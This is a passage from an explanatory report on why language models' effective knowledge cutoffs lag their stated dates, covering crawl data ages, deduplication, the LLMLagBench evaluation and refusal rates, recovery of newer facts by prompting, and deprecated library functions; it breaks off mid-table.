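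Some evidence suggests that OLMo 2's facts are old as well as its wording. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the base models unfinished sentences about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The models completed 81% of the sentences with an answer that had once been right but was out of date by 2023, and only 4% with the current one. The rest of the answers were invented. This fits the finding that both models match the Wikipedia of 2018 best, but it doesn't show that they lacked the newer facts, because the sentences gave no date.

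## Why older text outweighs newer text in training data

RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matches the Wikipedia of June 2019. Both versions were in the data, and the older wording occurred more often. Web crawls collect the same old pages repeatedly, and deduplication, which should remove the repeats, misses many of them. The data also contains less text about recent events, because people keep writing about an event for years and a crawl can collect only what they have written so far.

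### Old pages in new crawls

Common Crawl publishes a new dump of web pages about once a month. A dump's date is when the crawler, the program that downloads the pages, visited them. A page in the July 2026 dump may have been written that month or in 2009.

Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, of which 603 million, or 28%, come from addresses the crawler had never visited before. The share works out to 23% from the figures in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and 36% from those in its *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). Roughly two thirds to three quarters of each dump therefore comes from addresses the crawler had already visited. These shares don't measure the age of the text, though, because a newspaper's front page keeps its address while the text changes daily, and a newly discovered address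 may hold a ten-year-old document.

Some of the repetition follows from how the crawler chooses pages. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work at the Common Crawl Foundation, explain in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that Common Crawl chooses each month's pages from a database of its previous crawls, ranking the candidates by how central they are in the network of links between sites. They modelled the crawls from 2020 to 2025 as repeated samples from a changing population of domains (site names such as example.org). To fit the data, they had to assume that about 40% of domains form a permanent core that every crawl visits, while the others come and go. But a domain can stay in the core while its pages change. When they applied the same model to individual page addresses in an archive of German university websites, the core was only 6%.

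Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, compared the text itself in the same German archive, which has crawled about 150 academic domains roughly twice a year since 2012. They checked whether each text had already appeared, character for character, in an earlier crawl. In the June 2025 crawl, texts new to the archive made up only 40.5% of the tokens from web pages and 8.3% of those from PDF files. These figures probably overstate how much of the text was recent, because a changed date in the footer makes a whole page count as new, and because each crawl reaches only about half of the pages, so an old page can first appear in a later crawl.

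University websites may change more slowly than most. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compared two crawls of South Slavic websites made two years apart and found that 82% of the texts in the second had no near-copy in the first. Some of these may be old pages that the first crawl missed, since the second collection has up to twice as many texts. Still, the contrast with the German archive suggests that the proportion of old text varies a good deal across the web.

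A single dump covers many years, which is useful to historians of the web. Some servers report when a page last changed, and Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, added these dates to Common Crawl's index so that researchers could study change over time from one archive instead of downloading several. The mixture of ages is a problem for someone training a language model, because the dump date does not show how old each page is.

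### Dating the copies of Wikipedia

Cheng and colleagues used Wikipedia's public edit history to date the copies of its pages in the training data. Most web pages have no such record, so it is hard to tell how old a copy is.

Their search, outlined in the previous section, used the first 512 words of each page as its query, taken from the version from the month of the model's own Wikipedia copy. The search formula, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The researchers compared the ten candidates with the monthly versions by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They divided this distance by the candidate's length and required the lowest result to be under 0.2.

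Suppose a candidate document is 5,000 characters long. Turning it into the May 2019 version of the page takes 150 edits, and turning it into the March 2023 version takes 900. Dividing by the document's length gives 0.03 and 0.18. Both are under the limit, so the document counts as a copy of the page, and the researchers assign it to May 2019, the closer match. If nobody edited the page between May and June 2019, the document counts as half a copy for each month.

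In RedPajama, over 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues also report that a Common Crawl dump from 2023 contains many versions of Wikipedia pages dating back to 2016. The count is approximate because it includes at most ten candidates per page. But the query came from the newest version, which should favour newer copies, so the method is more likely to understate than overstate the share of old text. A second count, based on short word sequences that distinguish versions, gave similar results.

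The 2023 copy of Wikipedia generally contributes each page once, while older versions of a page often occur several times. In RedPajama's web data, researchers found ten identical copies of an article on the actor Adam Sandler with a filmography that ends in 2019. A model that uses this data is trained on the old article at least ten times as often as the new one.

### Copies that survive deduplication

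Developers try to remove such repeats. The simplest way is to compute a short fingerprint of each document and delete any document whose fingerprint has already occurred. Idahl and colleagues reduced 786 million web texts to 111 million this way. But changing one character changes the fingerprint, so the method removes only identical copies, and successive versions of an encyclopedia article are almost never identical.

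Cheng and colleagues found multiple copies of Wikipedia articles in three datasets, even though the developers of each had taken a different precaution against them. RefinedWeb's developers, whose dataset was used for the Falcon models, excluded Wikipedia's own site. Copies from other sites remained, including two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty with long passages that differ only in their reference numbers. C4's developers kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but two copies of the article on Natalie Portman still got through, apparently because one has line breaks where the other has spaces. RedPajama's developers removed repeated paragraphs, which should have caught the ten identical copies of the article on Adam Sandler that remain in the dataset.

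Fuzzy deduplication is meant for near-copies. A common version, MinHash, cuts each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so MinHash uses a randomized shortcut that finds similar pairs with high probability and dissimilar ones rarely. Idahl and colleagues give the formula for the settings they used to compare German datasets:

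probability of finding a pair = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The probability of detection is 92% for a pair with a similarity of 0.8, but only 5% at 0.5. Suppose the 2019 and 2023 versions of an article each contain 1,000 five-word sequences and have 667 in common. Together they contain 1,333 different sequences, so *s* is 667 ÷ 1,333, or about 0.5. Although two thirds of the wording is the same, the pair has only a 5% chance of detection, so both versions will probably stay in the training data. A stricter setting would catch more old versions, but it would also delete pages that merely resemble each other.

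Repeats can also accumulate across dumps. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes a dataset of 114 Common Crawl dumps, released between May 2013 and July 2024, for research on updating models month by month. Its developers removed near-copies within each dump but not between dumps. A page that stayed online unchanged throughout that period, and that the crawler fetched every time, could therefore appear 114 times in the full dataset, while a page that first went online in July 2024 could appear only once.

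### Pythia with and without duplicates

Removing duplicates from training data can make a model less current, rather than more, if the duplicates are the newest text, like the Pile's three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. Standard Pythia was trained on the Pile with these copies, and another version was trained on a deduplicated Pile without the extra ones.

Cheng and colleagues used their perplexity method to measure both standard Pythia and its deduplicated version. Standard Pythia has a sharp perplexity minimum at March 2020. The deduplicated version has no sharp minimum, and its effective cutoff is earlier. They attribute the shift to older Wikipedia pages in the Pile's web text, which carry more weight once the extra copies are removed. That web text is a small sample, 22 random chunks out of 3,679 from dumps between 2013 and 2020, but it was apparently enough to cause the shift.

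The comparison is close to a controlled experiment because the two models differ mainly in their data. But deduplication also changed other parts of the Pile, so some of the shift may not come from the triple copy of Wikipedia. A lack of new text is unlikely to explain the lag, since both models had the March 2020 version of Wikipedia. The comparison also helps explain why RedPajama lags and standard Pythia doesn't. RedPajama had a newer copy of Wikipedia, but only one, alongside far more web text.

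### The thin months before a crawl

Even if a developer could remove every outdated copy, there would still be less text about the last months before the crawl than about earlier months. An event first produces news reports. Analyses, encyclopedia articles, court rulings, textbooks and passing mentions follow over the next months and years, so a crawl soon after the event misses most of them.

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose half of all the text people will ever write about an event appears within 12 months, half of the remainder in the next 12 months, and so on. After *t* months, the share already written is 1 − 2^(−t/12).

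| Age of the event at the time of the crawl | Share of its eventual text |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% |
| 3 months | 16% |
| 6 months | 29% |
| 12 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 75% |
| 36 months | 87.5% |

An event from three months before the crawl has less than a third as much text as an equally important event from a year before it. For events spread evenly over the final year, the average is 28%. In the first section's example, the sales-tax threshold changed in August 2024, and the training data of the invented model Tern end in March 2025. On these assumptions, only a third of the text about the new threshold had been written by then, and the training data also include years of pages that give the old figure.

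How long people keep writing about a subject varies widely. Most of the text about a league football match may appear within a week, while lawyers write about an important statute for decades. A model's knowledge of the final months before its cutoff should therefore be less complete for law than for sport, even if the crawler collects text on both equally well.

Most of the evidence that training data cover recent months thinly is inferred from tests of models. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions about daily news and found that the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined gradually in the months before their cutoffs, likely because of "a lack of representation of recent news". *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar decline in models whose data run to about December 2023. It offers the same explanation and adds that interpretations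 of recent events may still be changing. Anthropic's separate, earlier dates for reliable knowledge fit this explanation, and its *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* says model knowledge is thin on "anything rare, recent, or niche".

Models trained only on old books and newspapers offer an unusual check, because their data cannot include later accounts of the events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several such models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Their prediction error began to rise around the cutoff, in some cases shortly before it. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text, the error stayed flat and even fell slightly for later events, so those events are probably not harder in themselves. However, the test favours events that a modern model knows, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite helped select them. People writing in 1913 may have thought some of these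 events unimportant and written little about them.

### Sites that block crawlers

Restrictions on crawling may further increase the share of old text in training data. Many websites have a robots.txt file listing the pages that automated programs may not download. Idahl and colleagues tried to download a sample of the pages in their archive again. They estimate that robots.txt rules now block 21% of the archive's web-page records and 19% of its PDFs, and that another 25% of the web-page records and 22% of the PDFs are no longer online.

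When a website blocks crawlers, the old text of its pages survives in archives. A developer who combines old and new crawls therefore gets earlier versions of a blocked page but not the current one. Common Crawl's decision to stop collecting the *New York Times* has a similar effect on datasets that still use older dumps containing the newspaper's articles.

The German figures may not hold for the web as a whole, and they don't show how much blocking changes any model's effective cutoff. News from a blocked site can still reach a model through other sites that report the same events. Developers can also buy access to text, and Anthropic's training data include material from other companies. Blocking probably matters most for models that depend on free web crawls.

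### What a curator can do

Curators of a training set can repeat the newest version of an important resource, as the Pile's curators did. This takes little extra compute for a single encyclopedia, but the number of copies has to suit the amount of old text. Three copies were enough for the Pile because it contained little web text. In RedPajama, three copies of the current article on Adam Sandler would still be outnumbered by ten copies of the old one. More repetition also makes the model more likely to memorize passages word for word, and with a fixed amount of training, every repeated page displaces another page. Curators also have to decide which resources to repeat, and tax codes or medical guidelines are easier to overlook than Wikipedia.

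Another option, which Ai2 suggests, is to filter out old versions more strictly so that only the most recent facts remain. Curators could do this for Wikipedia with the search and edit-distance method, but most websites have no version history to compare with. Deletion also removes information that people may want. For example, a model trained only on the current tax code can't explain what tax a shop owed in 2019.

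Choosing the order of deduplication is an easier approximation. *RedPajama* (2024) reports that the developers of its second version worked from the newest dump back to the oldest, which left fewer and fewer unique documents in the earlier crawls. The order doesn't affect the training text when copies are identical, but it determines which version survives when they differ slightly. A curator who works forwards from the oldest dump may delete a corrected page because it resembles the outdated one. Working backwards can also preserve outdated text, because the newest dump may include a copy from a neglected site that still displays the Wikipedia of 2018.

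Curators can also give recent crawls more weight. To test how much the year of a crawl matters, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's text from three datasets based on Common Crawl. They measured each model's error in predicting text from other years, relative to a model trained on the year in question. This error grew steadily with the distance in time, and it was larger when earlier models predicted later text than when later models predicted earlier text. The choice of crawl therefore affects what a model learns, even though every crawl contains old pages. But the error reflects all changes in the text, including style, subject matter and the range of sites that Common Crawl visits, which it expanded in 2017. It therefore doesn't show how many more current facts a model would learn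 from newer crawls.

Newer crawls also contain more text written by language models. Thomas and colleagues report that in the two datasets that extend beyond 2022, a detector's estimate of machine-written text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Phrases typical of it, such as "rich tapestry", became more common at the same time. Detectors make mistakes, but the two measures agree, which makes the trend credible. The trend could make recent crawls less useful, because a page that a language model wrote in 2025 may repeat what that model learned from 2022 text.

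Instead of retraining from scratch, a developer can continue pretraining on recent text, which then influences the model more than it would as a small part of the original mixture. The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, where the model loses what it learned earlier. The usual precaution is to mix in some older text, but this restores some of the older text's influence. The late stage also has to include newer versions of the material that needs updating. OLMo 2's pretraining had a second stage with a different mixture of data, yet the model still best matches Wikipedia as it was in 2018.

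None of these remedies can supply text that nobody has written yet. With the 12-month half-life, a curator would have to repeat every page about a three-month-old event roughly three times to give it as much text as an event from a year earlier. The model would then train on the first reports three times, including any errors that later accounts corrected.

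## Where a model's knowledge of news events falls off

Outsiders have neither the token probabilities nor the training data of most commercial models, but they can ask the models questions. In 2025, Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz in Poland built LLMLagBench, which asks a model about news events of the past few years. They score the answers and look for dates after which the average score falls. Such a date is a *partial cutoff* if the model still has some knowledge of later events. Many models have one partial cutoff, and their scores drop to almost nothing a year or more later.

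### The questions and the scores

The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped those that covered the same story. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, drafted about 8,400 questions from the articles. People checked every draft and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024 (Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare). They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the holiday falls on May 5 every year.

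Every model gets the same instructions to answer briefly, not speculate, and write "I don't know" if necessary. DeepSeek-V3 compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it 2 points if it has all the core ideas, 1 if it has some and 0 if it has none. To check these scores, two people rated answers to 500 of the questions. Their agreement with DeepSeek-V3 was 0.81 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

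Some points still come from luck or scoring errors. One question asks which of two tennis players won a semi-final, so a guess is right half the time. Another asks when the boxer George Foreman died. He died in March 2025, but DeepSeek-V3 may accept the plausible answer that he is still alive. Pęzik and colleagues examined a model derived from Mistral Small 3.2 on 252 questions about events after its cutoff. It got 2 points on 7.9% of them and 1 point on 10.7%, for an average of about 0.27 points per question. The original Mistral Small attempted only 15 answers about 2025, all wrong, and declined nearly everything else. A low average is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, especially in a model that rarely declines.

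### How the algorithm finds a drop

The researchers put the scores in order of event date and run an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which divides the series into segments. A boundary between two segments is a changepoint. PELT chooses the division with the lowest cost, and a common cost for detecting changes in an average is:

cost = Σ (score − average of its segment)² + penalty × number of changepoints

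The penalty is needed because the sum alone would be lowest if every score had its own segment. Each extra changepoint has to improve the fit by more than the penalty it adds.

Suppose the invented model Tern averages 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6 on events from October to December 2024, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 on events from January to March 2025, and 0.1, 0.0 and 0.2 on events from April to June 2025. The table compares the best ways to divide these nine months using no changepoints, one changepoint and two changepoints.

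| Changepoints | Sum of squares | Cost at a penalty of 0.2 | Cost at a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| After March 2025 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| After December 2024 and after March 2025 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.06 |

At a penalty of 0.2, the lowest cost is 0.46, so PELT reports a partial cutoff at the end of 2024 and a second drop three months later. At 0.5, it reports only the drop after March. The large drop appears either way, but the partial cutoff depends on the penalty, and Pęzik and colleagues don't state the one they used. They apply PELT to the 1,713 scores of individual answers, not to monthly averages. There are too many ways to divide that many scores to try each one, so the algorithm discards divisions that can't be the best.

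The dates have some error too. Pęzik and colleagues have updated their leaderboard since the paper came out. The drop for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has moved from July to September 2023, and the drop for the larger gpt-oss-120b has moved from September to August.

### Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4, gpt-oss and Gemma 3

The table gives the paper's results for the models discussed below, including each segment's average score where the paper reports it. The stated cutoff for gpt-oss-120b comes from OpenAI.

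| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected drops | Average scores | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 before the first drop | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 | 46% |
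| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 0.36, 0.14 | 13% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | 1.46 before the drop | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | 1.25 before the first drop | 99% |

xAI's Grok-4 is the simplest case, because its two changepoints are six weeks apart and mark a single decline. Its monthly score on the leaderboard falls from 1.71 in October 2024 to 1.25 in November, 1.00 in December, 0.23 in January and 0 in February 2025. Its refusal rate rose from 6.5% before the decline to 77% after it. xAI's stated cutoff date of November 2024 is therefore about right.

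Claude Sonnet 4's scores on news events dropped twice, nearly two years apart. In the later drop, its score fell from 0.73 on events from December 2024 to 0.23 on those from January 2025, and to 0 on those from February and March. Anthropic revised the model's reliable date from March to January 2025 without explaining why. January fits these scores much better than March, though even January may be slightly late for news.

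Pęzik and colleagues give OpenAI's stated cutoff for gpt-oss-120b as July 2024, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June. That is nine months after the detected drop, a somewhat smaller gap than they report. The model averaged about 0.27 on events from the first half of 2024, before the stated cutoff, and about 0.20 on events from the second half. Training data from the first half of 2024 apparently added little to its knowledge of the news. The model was also weak on earlier events, perhaps because its training text, according to the model card, focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge.

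Google's two Gemma 3 models have the same stated cutoff, but the 4B version's last drop comes four months before the 27B version's. The 4B version's average fell by only 0.22 points, and a drop that small is hard to date exactly, so the smaller model may not have had older data.

### The drop that eleven models share

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs may reflect separate stages of training. If so, Sonnet 4 was first pretrained on text up to early 2023, and Anthropic later added a limited amount of newer text. This could explain the drop in any single model, but 11 of the 35 models in their results have a drop in the week of February 19 or 26, 2023. Those 11 come from nine developers: AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage within days of each other. The paper doesn't discuss the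 coincidence, so the explanations below are inferences from the published scores.

One possibility is that the questions became harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no changepoint in early 2023, yet its monthly score fell from 1.46 in February to 0.68 in March and 0.86 in April, then recovered to 1.36 in May. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 1.71 to 1.11 in March and returned to 1.43 in April. The stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. Sonnet 4 had a similar dip on the questions about August 2021, scoring 0.79, compared with 1.34 for July and 1.39 for September. A batch of obscure questions is a better explanation than a training stage, because a training stage can't cause a dip that lasts only one month.

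Hard questions don't explain why some models' scores stayed lower. Sonnet 4 averaged 1.31 on events from 2022 and 1.03 on those from 2023, while DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 1.15 and 1.16. If the questions for all of 2023 had been harder, DeepSeek's score should have fallen too. GPT-5 is a poorer comparison because it scores so close to the maximum that harder questions might hardly affect it. More likely, the hard questions of March 2023 influenced where PELT placed the drop, and something else kept the later scores down.

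Shared web data could explain why the models' scores fall at about the same time. The web text in RedPajama ends in January 2023 and that of Falcon RW in February. Developers who relied on public collections from that period and added less text from later months would produce models with similar partial cutoffs. There is no direct evidence that these 11 models were built this way. The choice of newspapers could also matter, because just over half of the questions (871 of 1,713) come from the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. If web crawls collected less from either site after early 2023, many models would do worse at the same time. Comparing the scores for each newspaper would test this.

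Sonnet 4's monthly score fell to 0.54 in April 2024, then climbed to 1.21 in November, almost back to its average before the first drop. These later scores also don't look like the result of a single update with little new text. Anthropic may have added more text about late 2024 than about the spring, or the questions may have become easier again.

### What refusals do to the score

Wrong answers and "I don't know" both earn no points, so a falling average can mean that a model has less knowledge or that it declines to answer more often.

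Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of the questions about events before its first drop, in February 2023, and 46.8% of those about events between its two drops. If every refusal scores 0, the questions it answered averaged about 1.75 both before the first drop (1.25 ÷ 0.713) and after it (0.93 ÷ 0.532), so refusals account for the whole drop. The model may have lacked the newer facts and recognized this, or post-training may have made it more cautious about newer events, even those it had learned about. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives 0.77 before its drop and 0.28 after it, so its answers did get worse.

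A multiple-choice test that doesn't let a model decline can reveal some of the knowledge that is missed when it refuses to answer. Qian and colleagues tested models on dated US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, with answer options that a guess would get right about 27% of the time. GPT-5 chose correctly for 76% of the facts. In a separate version, each option also included a claim to know the answer or to be guessing, and GPT-5 chose a "know" option for only 38% of the facts. Among the facts for which it chose a "guessing" option, it had answered 61% correctly in the version without these claims. Picking the right figure from a list is easier than producing it, so refusals in LLMLagBench may hide less knowledge than this, but a refusal doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

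GPT-4o is a likely case of this. Its monthly score fell from 0.97 in October 2023 to 0.07 in November, and it declined 99% of later questions. This is the version that denied any record of the Biden–Xi meeting until the system prompt gave it a cutoff that was one month later. LLMLagBench would score that denial as 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash also declined 99% of questions after its last drop. Its score is 0 from July 2024, the month the model gives as its own cutoff, although Google states January 2025. It may have learned little about the second half of 2024, or learned to decline questions about it.

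After the last drop, refusal rates range from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99%. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models decline less often and are therefore more likely to invent answers. In most families the smaller model does decline less often, but usually by only a few points. The gap between the two Gemma models is unusually wide. Llama 3.1 8B declined 81% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B declined 86%. Claude 3 Haiku declined 97%, slightly more than the much larger Claude 3 Opus at 96%. Differences between developers can be far larger. Llama 3.1 8B declined more than twice as often as gpt-oss-120b. How the developer handles post-training therefore seems to matter more than size. All these rates are probably lower in ordinary conversations, because users rarely tell a model not to speculate.

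### Newer models

The leaderboard now covers 44 models, the newest from December 2025. Its questions end in October 2025, so they can't show where knowledge falls off for a model such as Claude Opus 5, which has a stated cutoff of May 2026. The table shows how three models from summer or late 2025 scored in the months around the time their knowledge declines.

| Events from | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
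|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1.86 | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| July 2024 | 0.91 | 1.69 | 1.49 |
| September 2024 | 0.51 | 1.83 | 1.40 |
| October 2024 | 0.36 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| November 2024 | 0.29 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| December 2024 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| January 2025 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.09 |
| February 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| March 2025 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.21 |
| May 2025 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.14 |

GPT-5's score fell by half between May and July 2024, well before its stated cutoff of September 30, which is consistent with its training data containing less about the final months. It still scored some points on events from October and November. These probably weren't all lucky guesses, because it averaged only 0.07 on 2025 events. GPT-5 may have learned about a few events after its stated cutoff, perhaps in post-training, but with about 30 questions a month, the evidence is suggestive at most.

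Opus 4.5 scored much lower on recent news than its documentation suggests. Its score had fallen to 0.62 by February 2025 and to 0.14 by May, the last month for which Anthropic calls its knowledge reliable. The leaderboard doesn't give its refusal rate, so part of the decline could come from the model refusing questions it could have answered. Either way, someone who asks Opus 4.5 about an election in April 2025 may not get an answer, even though the date falls within the "reliable" period.

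### Different questions, different cutoffs

CutoffBench is a second public tool for finding cutoffs from a model's answers. According to Pęzik and colleagues, it uses sports results and financial data, marks each answer right or wrong, and looks for the point where performance crosses a threshold. This method gives one date for each model and can't represent a partial cutoff. For Tern, the cutoff would be the end of December 2024 with a threshold of 1.2 points, or the end of March 2025 with a threshold of 0.5.

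In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) measured cutoffs with financial questions. Jia gave each model only a month and asked it to recall which way the market moved, repeating each question 20 times. The cutoff is the last month for which the recall rate exceeds 10%. Jia reports it only if the recalled directions are right more often than chance, which excluded three small Llama models. For the other models, the measured cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the dates their developers state.

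*Re-Search* (2026) quotes estimates made with this method for two models from 2026. The estimate for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose developer states no cutoff, is December 2024. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is July 2025, two months later than the date in DeepSeek's public summary, which covers only some of the training data. A measured cutoff can therefore be later than the published one.

Results for Meta's Llama models show how much a measured cutoff depends on the questions asked. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B both have a stated cutoff of December 2023, and their scores on LLMLagBench drop in February and September of that year. Jia found that Llama 3.1 70B could recall market directions up to the stated date. But when Qian and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for specific financial figures, its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. The wrong options in that test differed from the right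 one by about as much as the figure typically changes in a month, so the model needed to know a precise number. It could have read a good deal about the economy of 2022 without retaining one.

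## Answering with old facts when newer ones were in the training data

Most questions about a dated news event have only one answer, which a model either retained or didn't. But the answer to a question such as "Who is the champion?" changes over time, and the training data contain years of text naming earlier champions. A model can therefore give an old answer even when it has learned the newest one. In a large test of such questions that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, Llama 2 mostly gave answers from about 2019, although its pretraining data ran to September 2022. Changing the prompt recovered many of the newer answers.

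### The year a model answers from

Wikipedia has many tables with a row for each year or season, listing champions, office-holders or box-office records. Zhao and colleagues took 17,932 of them from the English edition of January 1, 2024, and had GPT-4 write questions that mention no date, such as which team won the UEFA Europa League. A program extracted the answers for different years from the tables. The final set has 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023 and nearly 16 on average. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found that 185 were correct.

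To score an answer, they count the words it shares with the correct one:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the model's answer + words in the correct answer)

Suppose someone asks a model who drives for the Mercedes Formula One team, and it answers "Lewis Hamilton, Valtteri Bottas". The answer's score depends on which year's drivers count as correct.

| Year | Correct answer | Shared words | F1 |
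|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Lewis Hamilton, Nico Rosberg | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2019 | Lewis Hamilton, Valtteri Bottas | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | Lewis Hamilton, George Russell | 2 | 0.5 |

The researchers score every answer against each year from 2000 to 2023, then average the scores for each year. The model answers from the year with the highest average, which was 2019 for Llama 2.

The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored only 17.2 out of 100 against the answers for 2022. Comparing each answer with whichever year it fitted best raised the average to 55.9, which means many of the model's answers had been right at some point. But this second figure is generous, because each question has about 17 correct answers from different years, and an invented answer can easily share a word with one of them.

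The answering year is also only an average over thousands of questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models about 18 recurring events and worked out which years each answer fitted. No model gave a consistent year across all 18. A model whose average answering year is 2019 may be up to date on one subject and ten years behind on another.

Ordinary post-training didn't solve the problem. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 70B trained to follow instructions, scored 16.2 against the 2022 answers, slightly below the base model.

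### Recovering the newer answers

Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of getting the newest answers out of Llama 2. The simplest was a prompt that put five example questions with their 2022 answers before the test question and added "As of year 2022, the answer is". This raised the score against the 2022 answers from 17.2 to 27.4. The score was 24.4 when the prompt kept the year but used only example questions whose answers don't change, such as the capital of France. It was 27.6 with the 2022 examples and no year, so the example answers alone were enough to indicate the period.

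The second method was fine-tuning, with no dates in the training text. To avoid teaching the model new facts, the researchers first sampled ten answers to each training question using the prompt above. They then trained the model on the 5,000 questions for which those samples came closest to the 2022 answer. The score rose to 27.9, 62% higher than the original model's.

The third method accounted for facts the model had never learned. For each training question, the researchers looked for the latest year whose answer the model could already produce, then trained it to name that year and give that answer. The table compares the results for the 70B model.

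| Method | Score on 2021 answers | Score on 2022 answers | Score on best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt for 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| Prompt for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuning to the latest known answer | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The prompting results are the best evidence that the model had learned newer facts but answered with older ones. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so apart from lucky guesses, the additional correct answers must come from facts already in the model.

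The fine-tuning seems to have changed which period the model tends to answer from, rather than added facts. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the improvement was no larger on test questions that resembled the training ones. When the researchers trained the model on the same kind of questions with answers from random years, it didn't shift towards recent answers.

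The 2021 results are easier to interpret than the 2022 results, because Llama 2's data ended in September 2022 and some of the 2022 answers date from after that. Fine-tuning the model to answer as of 2021 raised its score against the 2021 answers by nearly half, from 19.8 to 29.2. The remaining errors could involve facts that were missing from the training data or facts that were in it but that the model still didn't recall after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues can't tell which, because Meta hasn't published the training data.

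Recent facts were also harder to recover than older ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to different years, it did best with 2019 and less well with 2021 and 2022. They attribute this to people having had less time to write about the most recent facts. The prompt for 2022, which pushed the model towards its newest knowledge, also lowered the score on the best-fitting year from 55.9 to 54.1, which suggests slightly more answers that had never been true.

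### Tests on newer models

Llama 2 came out in 2023, but newer models have the same problem. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases where an open-weight model gives an outdated answer by default even though the newer one is recoverable. Putting a date before the question produced the newer answer in 61 to 81% of these cases.

In the same paper, the researchers tested where in the model the date has its effect. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers copied activations from a run whose prompt contained a time cue into a single layer of a run without one. In the upper layers, this changed the outdated answer in 72 to 85% of cases. The choice between the old and the new answer therefore seems to depend on a fairly late step in the computation. These percentages cover only facts for which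 the model had retained both the old and the new version, so they don't show how often outdated answers have this cause.

In Phan and Nguyen's Vietnamese test, the new map was a buried fact for 14 of 20 models, which gives some idea of how common buried facts are. Other facts may be buried less often, because the reform was only about a year old and the old map had been in use for much longer.

### Deprecated functions in code

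Programmers encounter the same problem when a software library's developers deprecate a function, which means they advise against using it and plan to remove it. PyTorch, a machine learning library, deprecated `torch.gels` in August 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`. In June 2021 it deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Old code stays online, so a model trained after June 2021 has probably seen all three names.

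In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), Wang, Huang and colleagues tested seven models on 145 replacements of this kind in eight Python libraries. They collected 9,022 pieces of public code that use a deprecated function and 19,103 that use its replacement. They cut each piece off just before the line with the function and had each model write that line. Depending on the model, 9 to 23% of the completions used either function, and 25 to 38% of those used the deprecated one.

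The code before the cut made a large difference. The table gives the deprecated share for four of the models.

| Model | After outdated code | After up-to-date code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
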